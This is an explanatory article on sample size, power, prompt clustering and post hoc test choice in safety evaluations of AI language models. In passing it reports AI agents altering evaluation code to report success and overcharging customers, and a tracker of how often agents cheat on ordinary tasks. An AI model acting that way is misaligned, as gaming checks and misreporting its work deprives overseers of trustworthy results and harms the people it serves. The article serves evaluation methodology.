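# Sample size and statistical power when the test is chosen after seeing the evaluation results

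## Power, detectable effects and why the test is sometimes chosen late

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when that effect exists. Researchers calculate it before a study to decide how many observations to collect. In a safety evaluation of an AI language model, the observations are the model's responses to a set of test prompts, and evaluators normally fix the number of prompts before the run. They calculate that number for a particular statistical test, but they often choose which test to use only after seeing the results. They may therefore have calculated the number of prompts for a test they never run.

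Many such evaluations compare two models. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a developer that calls a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. The guide also describes a safety evaluation as measuring whether a response makes harm more likely and how severe that harm would be. These are two different outcomes, and a test designed for one may suit the other poorly.

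### The parts of a test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model gives harmful answers more often than the old one. A stated grading rule marks each response as harmful or not, and the share of harmful responses is the harmful-output rate. Even if the two models are equally safe, their observed rates will rarely match exactly, because the counts vary slightly with the prompts drawn and from run to run. A statistical test is a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to attribute to that variation.

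The rule starts from a null hypothesis, here that both models have the same true rate. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and the other assumptions of the analysis hold. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a significance level, by convention 5%. If the models have the same true rate, the evaluator will wrongly reject the null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of ten years of statistical reform, stress that this limit holds only if the evaluator follows the sampling and analysis procedure the p-value was built for. A small p-value also does not mean that the effect is large. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) warns that with enough data, a trivial difference becomes significant.

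In a two-sided test, a difference in either direction counts against the null hypothesis, whereas in a one-sided test only one direction counts, and the evaluator must name it beforehand. A one-sided test needs fewer prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that detecting a fall in the harmful-output rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test and 4,670 with a two-sided test.

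Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. The minimum detectable effect, or MDE, is the smallest true effect that a given design and test would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. Basile, Sarvazyan and González (2026), in *How Many Samples Do We Need?*, compare datasets to telescopes and power to their resolution. A low-power test that finds no difference does not show that none exists, just as a blurred image does not show that there is only one star.

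The running example compares an old model with a harmful-output rate of 2% and a new one whose rate may have risen to 4%. The evaluator wants 80% power to detect that rise with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The prompts come in related groups of 20, but this first calculation treats them as unrelated. The standard formula for two proportions then gives about 1,140 prompts per model. With only 500 prompts per model, the power is about 46% and the minimum detectable effect (MDE) is roughly 3.3 percentage points, so the new model's rate would have to reach about 5.3% for the test to detect the rise 80% of the time.

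### A sample size belongs to a test

The power of 46% is for one test with 500 prompts per model. The calculation treats the prompts as unrelated and the two models' responses as separate samples, and uses the usual normal approximation at the 5% level. Other tests on the same responses have different power, as the table shows. Severity runs from 0 (safe) to 3 (high), the four-point scale in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026).

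| Test | What is actually true | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates, two-sided | Rate rises from 2% to 4% | 46% |
| Difference in rates, one-sided | Same rise | 58% |
| Difference in mean severity, two-sided | Same rise; both models' harmful responses spread evenly over grades 1 to 3 | 40% |
| Difference in mean severity, two-sided | Same rise; the old model's harmful responses spread evenly, the new model's all grade 3 | 77% |
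| Equivalence within 2 points | Both rates are 2% | 46% |
| Equivalence within 1 point | Both rates are 2% | close to 0 |

A test of mean severity has less power than a test of the rate of harmful responses when only the number of harmful responses changes, because the spread of grades adds noise. It has more power when the harmful responses also become more severe, since a test of rates ignores severity. An evaluator who does not know which kind of change to expect cannot tell in advance which test is better.

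The equivalence rows concern the claim that two models are equally safe. A non-significant difference does not show this, because there may have been too few prompts to detect a difference. The evaluator needs an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the rates differ by at least a stated margin. Rejecting it supports the claim that they differ by less. In the standard version, Patra and Jha explain, the evaluator checks whether a 90% confidence interval, a range of differences compatible with the data, lies wholly inside the margin. With 500 prompts per model and rates of 2%, that interval typically reaches about 1.5 points to either side of the estimate, so it almost never fits inside a margin of one point, even if the models' true rates are identical.

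Whether an existing test suite is large enough also depends on the claim. Kaur examined eight suites, assuming a harmful-output rate of 1% and unrelated prompts. Their power to detect a halving of that rate ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, had 22.6% power, which makes it too small for comparing two models that differ by that much. It is large enough to bound a single model's rate, however. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no harmful responses in 520 prompts would be about 0.5%, so a run with none is good evidence that the rate is below 1%.

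Researchers sometimes plan their sample size for one test and then use another. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports two planning calculations for a study of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter its user or agree too readily. A comparison of two proportions required 796 observations per condition, and a logistic regression, which models the odds of an outcome, required 1,839 in total. Both calculations assumed independent observations, but the final analysis used a third method that allows for repeated measurements, so the paper describes the calculations as approximate benchmarks. The mismatch probably did little damage because one of the paper's datasets had 19,000 responses, but a study that had collected exactly 1,839 would have had less margin for error.

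### Prompt families

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in a set of safety prompts. Prompt writers tend to start from a modest number of templates, scenarios or topics and write variations on each. Prompts that share an origin form a prompt family (a cluster, in statistics), and the responses to them tend to agree.

Suppose an evaluator tests a model with twenty rewordings of one request for a dangerous drug dose. If the model refuses the first, it will probably refuse most of the rest, and if it answers the first, it will probably answer many of them. The later responses add some evidence, but much less than responses to nineteen requests on unrelated subjects would. Counting all twenty as separate evidence therefore overstates the effective sample size.

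It would be equally wrong to count a family as a single observation, because rewordings carry some information of their own. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, reformulated harmful requests by translating them into another language and back, or by mixing languages, and found that using one standard wording understates how much a safety result depends on form. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much the information from rewordings overlaps, as the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between families. At 0 the prompts behave as if unrelated, and at 1 a whole family gives only as much information as one prompt. Even the running example's ICC of 0.10, in families of 20, inflates the variance of an estimated rate by a factor of 2.9, called the design effect, so 500 prompts give the precision of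 about 172 unrelated ones.

The amount of overlap varies widely between real evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, with and without allowance for grouping. On MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems repeated in several languages for a total of 2,500 questions, allowing for grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the set gives about as much precision as 700 unrelated questions. On RACE-H, a reading test with several questions per passage, the ratio was only 1.10. These are tests of ability, and their correlations may not carry over to harmful outputs, but grouping is common in safety work too. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how safely AI agents act, has 1,249 rows derived from 152 source scenarios, so its uncertainty analysis resamples whole scenarios. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits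 a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all responses to them as one unit, which reduces one of its sets from 195 rows to 75 units.

### Why evaluators settle the analysis late

Evaluators can avoid a mismatch between sample size and test by choosing the test first. Sometimes they could have done so and did not, but sometimes they cannot, for good reasons. The most basic is that models do things nobody thought to measure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected cases from the transcripts of agents, which are models that act through software tools. Some agents had altered the evaluation code to report success, and some had refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. A pass-or-fail score does not reveal this behavior, and a plan written around the score contains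 no test for it.

Official evaluators have built this kind of discovery into their procedure. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and partners, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) tell researchers to start with a broad question, read transcripts, and only then refine the question into something measurable. In their example, a model did unexpectedly badly on 40 security challenges. The transcripts showed that it had sometimes declined key steps as too dangerous, so they wrote a grading scheme with four categories of refusal, which no one could have specified from the pass rate.

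Severity scores cause a different problem. At a harmful-output rate of 2%, about 490 of 500 responses score zero, so a few high grades determine the mean. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, counts a refusal or an empty reply as zero in its measure of expected harm, and also reports severity among compliant responses alone. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) shows severity among unsafe responses in its main text and among all responses in an appendix. These two kinds of measure can disagree. If a model stops giving mildly harmful answers but keeps giving the worst ones, mean severity rises among harmful responses and falls among all responses. In the running example, the mean among harmful responses would also rest on only about 30 responses from both models combined, and an evaluator may not discover this until they open the results.

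A wrong guess at the base rate can also make the planned sample size or test unsuitable. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one language model graded the responses of others under twelve versions of its instructions, and DeepSeek V3's harmful-output rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. A rate borrowed from an earlier publication may be wrong by a similar factor. If the old model in the running example turned out to have a rate of 10%, the planned 1,140 prompts would detect a two-point rise with a power of only about 33%. If the rate were far below 2%, there would be too few harmful responses for the normal approximation to be reliable, and the evaluator would have reason to switch to an exact test.

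Graders also change their criteria as they read outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this *criteria drift* after watching nine industry practitioners use a tool for grading model outputs. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The outputs were entities, or names of things, extracted from social media posts. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first failed any output that contained an entity other than a proper noun, but later wanted only most of the entities to be proper nouns.

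Nine people doing a harmless task provide only weak evidence about how people grade harm, but the mechanism is plausible there too, and *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) still builds on the idea in designing a scoring tool. It is less clear whether drift improves the criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) suggested that people may be fitting their criteria to the particular outputs they see. Shankar and colleagues doubted that more time would settle the matter, since their participants had adapted the criteria to the model's behaviour. Under either reading, revising the grading rule redefines the harmful-output rate, so for planning it is a new outcome with a new base rate and new power.

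A pilot, a small trial run before the main one, would expose many of these problems, but release schedules often leave no room for it. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers said that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks, and researchers often share one connection with a usage cap. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) compared a chatbot with and without an added safety layer, sorting responses to risky conversations into four categories. Without pilot data to estimate how often each category would occur, the researchers calculated their sample, 197 conversations per model, for a simpler paired test of proper against improper responses. They expected the planned four-category analysis to have at least as much power. That is reasonable if the safety layer shifts responses among several categories.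 If it changes only the split between proper and improper, a test that is also sensitive to other patterns will usually have less power, and 197 conversations will be too few.

### Three meanings of "post hoc"

Researchers use the Latin phrase *post hoc*, "after this", for three practices that carry quite different risks.

Post hoc choice of test means choosing the test, outcome, grading rule, exclusions or correction after seeing the results. The candidate tests are all the tests the analyst might have used, whether or not they were listed beforehand. Picking the one with the smallest p-value raises the false-alarm rate above 5%. An analyst may choose late in good faith for the reasons above, but the false-alarm rate is still not guaranteed to stay at or below 5%.

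Observed power is power calculated after the study, using the observed effect as if it were the true one. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports in an appendix an "achieved power" above 0.99 for a difference of 12.8 percentage points that was already highly significant, and the figure adds nothing to the p-value. The same appendix also gives the standardised difference that 200 responses per group would detect with 80% power. This is a minimum detectable effect (MDE), which depends on the design and the test and is informative whatever the results were. The label "observed power" is not always accurate. Kaur's template for reporting evaluations has a row with that name, but the calculation uses an effect fixed in advance, so the result is ordinary power.

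In exploratory analysis, researchers look for patterns without claiming to have confirmed them. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* labels its comparisons of individual models exploratory and bases its main claim on one pooled test. Dubois and colleagues encourage exploration but insist that it is not rigorous evidence without systematic statistical analysis. Evaluators who notice refusals in a set of transcripts are exploring. If they then test on those same transcripts whether the new model refuses more often than the old one, and report the p-value as though they had planned the test, they have chosen the test post hoc.

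## Theory: how many prompts are needed when prompts come in groups

If the evaluator commits before the run to a single two-sided test comparing the two models' harmful-output rates at the 5% level, the number of prompts needed depends on the desired power and the two rates the evaluator wants to tell apart. If the prompts come in families, it also depends on family size and the ICC, which is usually the hardest of these to know in advance.

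### Independent prompts

In the simplest case the prompts are unrelated and each model gets its own set. A response is either harmful or not, so at a true rate of p a single outcome has variance p(1 - p), and the rate observed over n prompts has variance p(1 - p)/n. The two samples are separate, so their variances add. The square root of the sum is the standard error (SE) of the difference between the observed rates:

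SE = √( (p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂)) / n )

With enough prompts, the estimated difference follows a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution around the true one. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, because a normal variable exceeds a point 0.84 standard errors below its mean 80% of the time. The true difference must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives the standard formula:

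n = (z for the level + z for the power)² × (p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂)) / (p₂ - p₁)²

In the running example, the squared term is 7.85, the two variances sum to 0.058 and the squared difference is 0.0004, which gives 1,139 prompts per model after rounding up. Some calculators use the average of the two rates to set the threshold and return 1,141. The size of the effect to be detected matters far more than this difference in formula. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes 3,823 prompts per model. Keeping the original rise but increasing the power to 90% takes 1,524.

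### The design effect

Now put the prompts into families of m, and suppose that any two outcomes in the same family have a correlation equal to the ICC. If each outcome has variance V, the variance of a family's total contains m variances and m(m - 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of different prompts. The covariances are each ICC × V. Dividing by m² turns the total into a mean:

variance of a family's mean = (V/m) × (1 + (m - 1) × ICC)

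Different families are independent, so averaging over F families divides this variance by F. The result is V/(Fm), the variance for Fm unrelated prompts, multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m - 1) × ICC.

At a harmful-output rate of 2%, an ICC of 0.10 is a strong tendency for responses in the same family to agree. If one response in a family is harmful, the chance that another response in that family is also harmful is 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98, or about 12%, instead of 2%.

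With families of 20, the design effect is 2.9, and the running example needs 3,301 prompts per model, or 166 families. An evaluator who runs only 1,139 prompts in such families and analyses them correctly has a power of about 38%. If the analysis ignores the grouping, the standard error is too small by a factor of 1.7, and the test rejects a true null hypothesis about 25% of the time instead of 5%. The 38% and 25% figures assume that each model has its own families.

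Researchers who run field trials have planned around this problem for decades, because they often assign a treatment to whole villages or schools. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty policies, gives an example in its guide *Power calculations* with 50 people per cluster and an ICC of 0.07. The standard error and the minimum detectable effect both roughly double, and restoring the original precision takes about four times as many people.

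The derivation above holds for families of equal size. If sizes vary, the large families contribute most of the correlated pairs, and m in the design effect becomes the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the total number of prompts. Suppose half the families have 5 prompts and half have 35. The average is still 20, but the design effect rises from 2.9 to about 4.0. A prompt set with a few heavily reworded scenarios therefore carries less information than its average family size suggests.

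### Estimating the grouping from data

After a run, the evaluator no longer has to assume an ICC in order to calculate a standard error. Miller takes a formula from the social sciences, the clustered standard error, that uses the observed agreement within families:

clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ - s̄)(sⱼ - s̄) )

Here n is the total number of prompts, sᵢ is the score on prompt i (1 if the response is harmful, 0 if not) and s̄ is the mean score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts in the same family. If outcomes within families are unrelated, the products tend to cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error.

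If 500 prompts come in 25 families of 20 and 10 of the prompts produce harmful responses, the observed rate is 2%. The ordinary standard error is 0.63 percentage points, and both figures are the same however those 10 prompts are spread across the families.

| Where the 10 harmful responses fall | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of ten families | 0.63 points | 0.49 points |
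| Two in each of five families | 0.63 points | 0.80 points |
| All ten in one family | 0.63 points | 1.96 points |

In the first row, the clustered standard error is smaller than the unclustered one because the harmful responses are spread more evenly across groups than would usually happen by chance. With so few harmful responses, the clustered standard error is itself an uncertain estimate.

Miller's comparisons of clustered and ordinary standard errors also allow rough estimates of the ICCs in existing tests. The largest gap was on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of 9.3, which at about 16 questions per passage implies an ICC near 0.54. The same calculation gives about 0.28 for the translated mathematics problems in MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. These estimates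 assume equal family sizes, so the one for DROP is probably somewhat too high.

These values may not carry over to safety prompts, and the number of families needed depends heavily on the assumed ICC. With 20 prompts per family, the running example needs 111 families per model if the ICC is 0.05, 166 if it is 0.10 and 360 if it is 0.28. J-PAL recommends taking the ICC from earlier data on a similar population and checking how the answer changes under other plausible values. For prompts, the closest equivalent to such data is an earlier run of the same families on a similar model.

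### Why more rewordings soon stop helping

The effective sample size is the prompt count divided by the design effect, or Fm/(1 + (m - 1) × ICC). As m grows, this approaches F/ICC but never exceeds it. At an ICC of 0.10, a family is worth at most 10 unrelated prompts. Nine rewordings are worth 5 unrelated prompts, 20 are worth about 6.9, and 100 are worth about 9.2.

The next table gives the requirement for the running example, again at an ICC of 0.10 and with separate families for each model. The prompt counts are for whole families.

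| Prompts per family | Design effect | Families per model | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,139 | 1,139 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 319 | 1,595 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 217 | 2,170 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 166 | 3,320 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 135 | 6,750 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 125 | 12,500 |

Going from 20 to 100 prompts per family reduces the number of families needed by 41 but adds more than 9,000 prompts in total. With 113 families or fewer, no number of rewordings gives 80% power, and 114 families would need more than 5,000 prompts each.

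Large families can still make sense when new ones are expensive. J-PAL notes that interviewing one more person in a village is usually cheaper than adding a village, and the same holds for prompts: a language model can reword a request almost for free, whereas a new scenario may take an expert hours to write and check. For a fixed budget, the most precise family size is

m = √( (cost of a new family / cost of one more prompt) × (1 - ICC) / ICC )

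The cost of a new family here excludes running and grading its prompts. If a new family costs 25 times as much as one more prompt, the best family size at an ICC of 0.10 is 15 prompts. At the same ICC, 20 is the best size only if a new family costs about 44 times as much. Human grading lowers the best size because the twentieth rewording costs as much to grade as the first.

### The smallest rise a fixed set can detect

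Often the prompt set already exists, and the evaluator wants to know the minimum detectable effect. The evaluator can find it by replacing n with the effective sample size in the same formula and solving for the new rate. Because the new rate also affects the variance, it appears on both sides of the equation, and a short numerical search is the easiest way to find it.

In the running example, 500 unrelated prompts per model were enough to detect a rise to about 5.3%. If the 500 prompts form 100 families of 5, the new rate has to reach about 6.1%. It has to reach about 7.0% with 50 families of 10, and about 8.7% with 25 families of 20. The figures for grouped prompts assume an ICC of 0.10 in both models and separate families for each model. With 25 families, the new model would have to be more than four times as harmful as the old one for the evaluator to count on noticing. When a study's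 size is already fixed, both J-PAL and Miller recommend doing this calculation beforehand to decide whether the study is worth running as it stands.

### Giving both models the same prompts

Most evaluators do not write a separate set of prompts for each model. They run both models on the same set, which lets them compare the responses prompt by prompt. Each prompt then yields a difference of 1 (only the new model's response is harmful), -1 (only the old model's is) or 0 (the two agree). Only the discordant prompts, those on which the models disagree, carry information about which model is worse. The variance of the differences is the discordant share minus the squared difference in rates, so the formula becomes:

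n = (z for the level + z for the power)² × (discordant share - (p₂ - p₁)²) / (p₂ - p₁)²

In the running example, suppose that 1% of prompts draw a harmful response from both models, 1% from the old model only and 3% from the new model only. The rates are still 2% and 4%, the discordant share is 4%, and the evaluator needs 778 prompts before any allowance for grouping. This is fewer than 1,139 because the models tend to fail on the same prompts. If they failed independently, the discordant share would be 5.84% and pairing would not reduce the number of prompts below 1,139, though the evaluator would still avoid writing a second set. If the new model failed on every prompt that the old one failed on, the share would be 2% and 385 prompts would be enough. All of these cases have the same harmful-output rates, so the evaluator also needs to estimate the discordant share from earlier runs.

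Grouping still matters in a paired design, but the design effect now takes the ICC of the differences in place of the ICC of the outcomes. Some topics may be dangerous for both models, and that shared tendency cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. What remains is the extent to which the gap between the models varies from family to family. Suppose each model's outcomes have an ICC of 0.10, the families have 20 prompts and 4% of prompts are discordant:

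| How family tendencies compare across the two models | ICC of differences | Prompts needed | Families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly correlated | 0.008 | 894 | 45 |
| In between | 0.05 | 1,516 | 76 |
| In between | 0.10 | 2,254 | 113 |
| Unrelated | 0.146 | 2,940 | 147 |

The number of families needed more than triples from the top row to the bottom, even though the ICC of the outcomes is the same in every row. Two versions of one model with similar safety training probably resemble the top row. A new model that has picked up one specific weakness, such as compliance with requests in a certain language, would be closer to the bottom, since its extra failures would concentrate in a few families. Safety evaluators particularly want to catch this kind of change. An evaluator who assumes that pairing removes the problem of grouping may therefore have too few families when the models differ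 unevenly across families.

### Comparisons between and within families

The same reasoning applies to comparisons other than old model against new. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an added instruction, such as a request to play a role, makes a model more harmful. One design adds the instruction to every prompt in half of the families and leaves the rest unchanged. Some families are more dangerous than others, and by chance these may end up mostly in one half. Because this design compares different families, grouping multiplies the variance of the comparison by 1 + (m - 1) × ICC.

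The other design adds the instruction to half of the prompts in every family. If the dangerous topics raise the rate equally with and without the instruction, their effect cancels out. Only the variation within families is left, and the variance is 1 - ICC times the variance for unrelated prompts. With rates of 2% and 4%, families of 20 and an ICC of 0.10, the comparison between families needs 3,301 prompts per condition, and the comparison within families needs about 1,025. That is fewer than the 1,139 needed with unrelated prompts, so grouping helps here. The advantage shrinks if the instruction works in only some families.

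The second design cannot be used for some questions. For example, an evaluator who compares a model's safety on medical topics with its safety on weapons topics cannot put both topics in one scenario, so the evaluator has to find more scenarios.

### Repeated responses to the same prompt

Language models usually give varying answers to the same prompt, so an evaluator can also collect more data by running each prompt several times. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts to show what this achieves. Each prompt has its own average score x, which varies from prompt to prompt. Around that average, individual responses vary with a variance of σ². With n unrelated prompts and K responses to each,

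variance of the mean score = (Var(x) + average σ² / K) / n

Extra responses shrink only the second part. In Miller's example, questions have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two responses per question then reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of responses can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Responses to the same prompt are in effect another family, so the same ceiling applies. In Miller's example, Var(x) is 1/12 and the total variance is 1/4, so the ICC of repeated responses is 1/3. However many times a question is repeated, its responses can never be worth more than three single responses to unrelated questions. For harmful outputs, the value of repeating a prompt depends on how the 2% rate arises. Repetition would be as good as writing new prompts if every prompt had a 2% chance of a harmful response on each run, but it would add nothing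 if the model always failed on 2% of prompts and never on the others.

For two models on the same prompts, Miller combines these parts into one formula:

n = (z for the level + z for the power)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / d²

A and B are the models, d is the difference to detect, and ω² is the variance of the gap between the two models' average scores on a prompt. The formula based on discordant prompts is the special case of yes-or-no outcomes with one response per model. For grouped prompts, Miller replaces each variance with a version that includes the products within families. Estimating the variances separately requires earlier data with many responses per prompt, and Miller advises sampling whole families if the evaluator uses only part of that data.

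For two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, Miller calculates an ω² of 1/9 and concludes that detecting a difference of three points takes about 969 questions. Those assumptions should give an ω² of 1/12 and about 727 questions. Miller's advice that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions rests on this example, which has neither a low base rate nor any grouping, so the advice is of little help in deciding how many prompts a study of rare harmful outputs needs.

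Miller advises against trying to remove the second part of the variance by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. On true-or-false questions with evenly spread success rates, a temperature of zero turns each rate into 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. In other cases it also shifts the average score. That shift would be serious in safety work, because a prompt that draws a harmful response once in 50 runs would typically draw none at temperature zero, while users would still get that response at the ordinary setting.

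### Which prompts the claim is about

All of these formulas rest on a choice to treat the families as a sample from a larger population of possible families. NIST, the US standards agency, published guidance on this choice in February 2026 (AI 800-3). NIST's *New Report* defines "benchmark accuracy" as a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" as its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

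The same distinction applies to harmful outputs. If a developer claims only that a new model does worse on these particular 500 prompts, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty, so the ICC between prompts doesn't matter. Only the variation between runs is left, and the evaluator can reduce it as far as the budget allows by repeating the prompts. But a claim about how the model will treat its users also covers prompts nobody has written yet, so the number of prompt families limits how precise the estimate can be.

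NIST recommends considering the more flexible generalized linear mixed model. For harmful outputs, this model expresses the log-odds of a harmful response as the sum of a baseline, a shift for the new model, and a random term for each family that raises or lowers the log-odds for all its prompts together. NIST tested this approach on 22 language models and three tests of ability. When the mixed model fitted the data well, its estimates of generalized accuracy were close to those from simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals. The mixed model requires more assumptions, though the evaluator can check some of them against the data.

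The evaluator's choice of random terms can determine the result. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study that covers safety benchmarks, includes a random term for each prompt because the same prompts recur across several conditions and runs. This term accounts for repeated responses to the same prompt, but it would not account for similarity between different prompts that share a template.

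*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers, with many review comments per paper, and two reasonable analyses gave very different p-values. A paired test on the averages for each paper gave a p-value of 0.046 for the difference in correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2. A mixed model of the individual comments, with one random term per paper, gave a p-value below 0.001. The study attributes the smaller p-value to the mixed model's greater power, which is plausible, but the model may also understate the uncertainty. A single random term per paper implies that the true difference between the reviewers is the same in every paper. If the difference varies, the model leaves out the variation that the ICC of the differences measures, and its p-value is too small. The study also fitted the model with variational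 Bayes, a fast approximation that tends to understate uncertainty.

Software for mixed models often reports the ICC on the log-odds scale, but the design effect should be calculated from the correlation between the yes-or-no outcomes. At a harmful-output rate of 2%, an outcome ICC of 0.10 corresponds to roughly 0.45 on the log-odds scale if the family terms are normally distributed. An evaluator who put 0.45 into the formula would get a design effect of about 9.6 instead of 2.9, and would plan for more than three times as many prompts as necessary.

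### Planning by simulation

Mixed models, designs with uneven families, and designs with several levels of grouping rarely have a simple sample-size formula. J-PAL recommends simulation for complex designs like these. The researcher creates an artificial dataset with the planned structure and a known effect, runs the test on it, and repeats both steps at least 1,000 times. The share of runs in which the test rejects the null hypothesis is the estimated power. With 1,000 repetitions and a power near 80%, the estimate is accurate to about 2.5 percentage points either way.

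For the running example, the evaluator would draw a random term for each of 166 families per model, generate 20 responses from each family at average rates of 2% and 4%, and apply the planned test. Repeating this with no difference between the models also shows whether the false-alarm rate is 5%, as the formulas assume. A simulation still needs an accurate value for the ICC and, in a paired design, for how much the gap between the models varies across families.

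### A public example with 25 scenarios

The ceiling matters most for tests built from a small number of elaborate scenarios, as tests of AI agents often are. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the cheating rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and lists 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that each variant of a scenario runs five times.

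With 25 scenarios, each contributes up to 4 percentage points to the average. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, almost the same as the two Claude models. A score of 0.8% could come from cheating in a fifth of the runs of a single scenario. The average alone does not distinguish an agent that cheats in only one scenario from one that cheats occasionally in all of them.

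If runs of the same scenario had an ICC of 0.10, which is only an assumption, the 25 scenarios could never give a more precise estimate than 250 unrelated runs, however often Gray Swan repeated them. At an ICC of 0.50, the limit would be 50 runs. Faisal quotes an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, about as wide as a 95% interval from 140 unrelated runs. If it is a 95% interval and includes the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios, the ICC for that model can be at most about 0.18. Scenarios in the same environment may also resemble each other, in which case having only 11 environments would also limit the precision.

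Suppose Gray Swan wanted a future round to separate two agents whose true rates were 0.8% and 4.1%. With separate scenarios for each agent, that would take about 341 independent runs per agent, which requires at least 35 scenarios per agent at an ICC of 0.10. With 25 scenarios, power could not exceed about 67%, and the normal approximation behind that figure is doubtful at rates this low. In practice the agents face the same scenarios, so a paired analysis could do better if the gap between them is fairly steady across scenarios. The large differences on the tracker are not in doubt. Gray Swan measured 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, nearly 18 points above the best model, and 25 scenarios are enough to detect a much smaller gap at an ICC of 0.10. For agents near the top of the ranking, new scenarios would add more information than further runs of the existing ones.

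## Theory: what choosing the test after the results does to error and power

The sample sizes so far assume that the evaluator runs the one test they planned. An evaluator who waits for the results can choose among several tests, and how they choose changes the power and the false-alarm rate (Type I error rate). Depending on the rule for choosing, a planned power of 80% can become almost 100% or less than 35%.

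### Reporting the most favourable test

Suppose the old and new models are equally safe, and the evaluator runs K tests at the 5% level and reports the one with the smallest p-value. The evaluator raises a false alarm if at least one test rejects the null hypothesis. The false-alarm rate is at least 5%, because each test alone has a 5% chance of rejecting. It is at most the sum of the tests' separate rates, K × 5%. This upper bound reaches 100% when K is 20.

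The false-alarm rate is 5% if the tests always agree. It reaches its upper limit, 5% times the number of tests, if no two of them ever reject together, as happens with one-sided tests in opposite directions. An evaluator who checks which model did worse and then runs a one-sided test in that direction therefore has a false-alarm rate of 10%. Independent tests give a rate in between. Each has a 95% chance of not rejecting, so the chance that at least one of K tests rejects is 1 - 0.95^K, which is 22.6% for five tests and 64% for twenty.

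Tests on the same responses are often strongly correlated. In the running example, with 1,139 unrelated prompts per model, suppose the evaluator can test either the harmful-output rate or mean severity. If the harmful responses are spread evenly over the three harmful grades, the two test statistics have a correlation of about 0.92, and reporting the better result raises the false-alarm rate only to about 7%. The rate rises more when the tests are less correlated. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (Rubin, 2024) discusses a simulation by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) in which a researcher could test either of two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5, or their average. The false-alarm rate was 9.5%, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests.

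These limits hold only if each candidate test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% on its own. A test that ignores prompt families exceeds 5%, so in the running example any list of candidates that includes one has a false-alarm rate of at least about 25%.

### Why running only one test does not help

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that analysts can have the same problem even if they run only one test, chosen because it made sense once they saw the data. Many of these analysts would say the problem doesn't apply to them. It does if they would have run a different test had the data come out differently.

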